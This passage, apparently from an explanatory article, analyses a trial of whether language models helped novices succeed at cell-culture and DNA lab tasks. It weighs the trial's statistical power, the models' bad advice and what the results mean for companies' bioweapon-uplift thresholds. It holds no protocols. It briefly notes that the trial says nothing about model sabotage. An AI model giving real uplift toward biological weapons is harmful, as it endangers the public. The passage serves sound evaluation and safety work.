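| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Grew cells successfully, among those who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The difference in the main measure was not statistically significant, and only the last row shows a difference that was. People with language models also tended to get further through the tasks, with a higher proportion reaching 21 of the 22 tracked steps.

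On the thin reading, the four people in the first group who completed the core tasks show that novices can do so with a model's help. But five people completed them without a model, so the four successes are not evidence that the models made the difference. A threshold about a model's help needs a comparison group, which is one of Gupta and colleagues' main points.

The trial is also weak evidence that the models made no difference. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, but so few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Combining the results from all the tasks, they estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 times. The upper end could serve as a limit in Redwood Research's sense, though only for similar users with similar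 models. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case.

#### Whose limits the trial measured

Participants may not have known how to use the models well. For example, 40% of those with access never uploaded an image, although a photograph can help a model work out why an experiment is failing. One of the trial's authors, writing for METR, says that such trials measure a model's maximum capability combined with people's ability to use it. But among those with access, the people who used the models most were no more successful at growing cells, so more use alone would probably not have been enough.

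The models also made important mistakes. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, examined the records of the DNA task. They found that only 29 people in the language-model group used both the right pieces of DNA and the right method in their final attempt, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded. The original analysis had compared those 12 with the 56 people it counted as having requested the right materials, which made a lack of practical skill seem to be the main obstacle. Many of the 56 had requested several pieces of DNA and then used the wrong ones.

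Choosing the pieces requires no practical skill, and the models often gave bad advice about it. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer made several of these mistakes, so a new trial might find a larger benefit. We can't be sure how large, because some of the people who received bad advice might have failed at the practical work anyway.

The benefit also depends on the kind of task. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a study of biological tasks done entirely on a computer, in which novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. A model could therefore cross a threshold for help with planning or analysis well before one for help with laboratory work.

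#### Which thresholds the trial informs

The trial is most relevant to thresholds about helping people with little training make known biological weapons, such as Anthropic's lower weapons threshold and OpenAI's High level for biology. It still leaves out some of the difficulty, because the researchers provided the laboratory and materials and didn't require participants to combine the tasks into one continuous process. The trial provides little direct evidence about whether a model could replace a world-leading specialist, and none about whether a model could carry out sabotage.

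Estimating harm from a measured benefit, the last of Redwood Research's four steps, is also hard. In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters considered a future repeat of the trial in which language models made novices five times as successful. They associated that result with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

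Trials like this are too slow to run before every release. Companies launched four new frontier models during this trial. Writing for METR, the trial author proposes running such trials about twice a year and using them to check the faster tests companies can run on each model. When a company releases a model between trials, it has to combine its tests of that model with an estimate of how much users would gain, based on older models.
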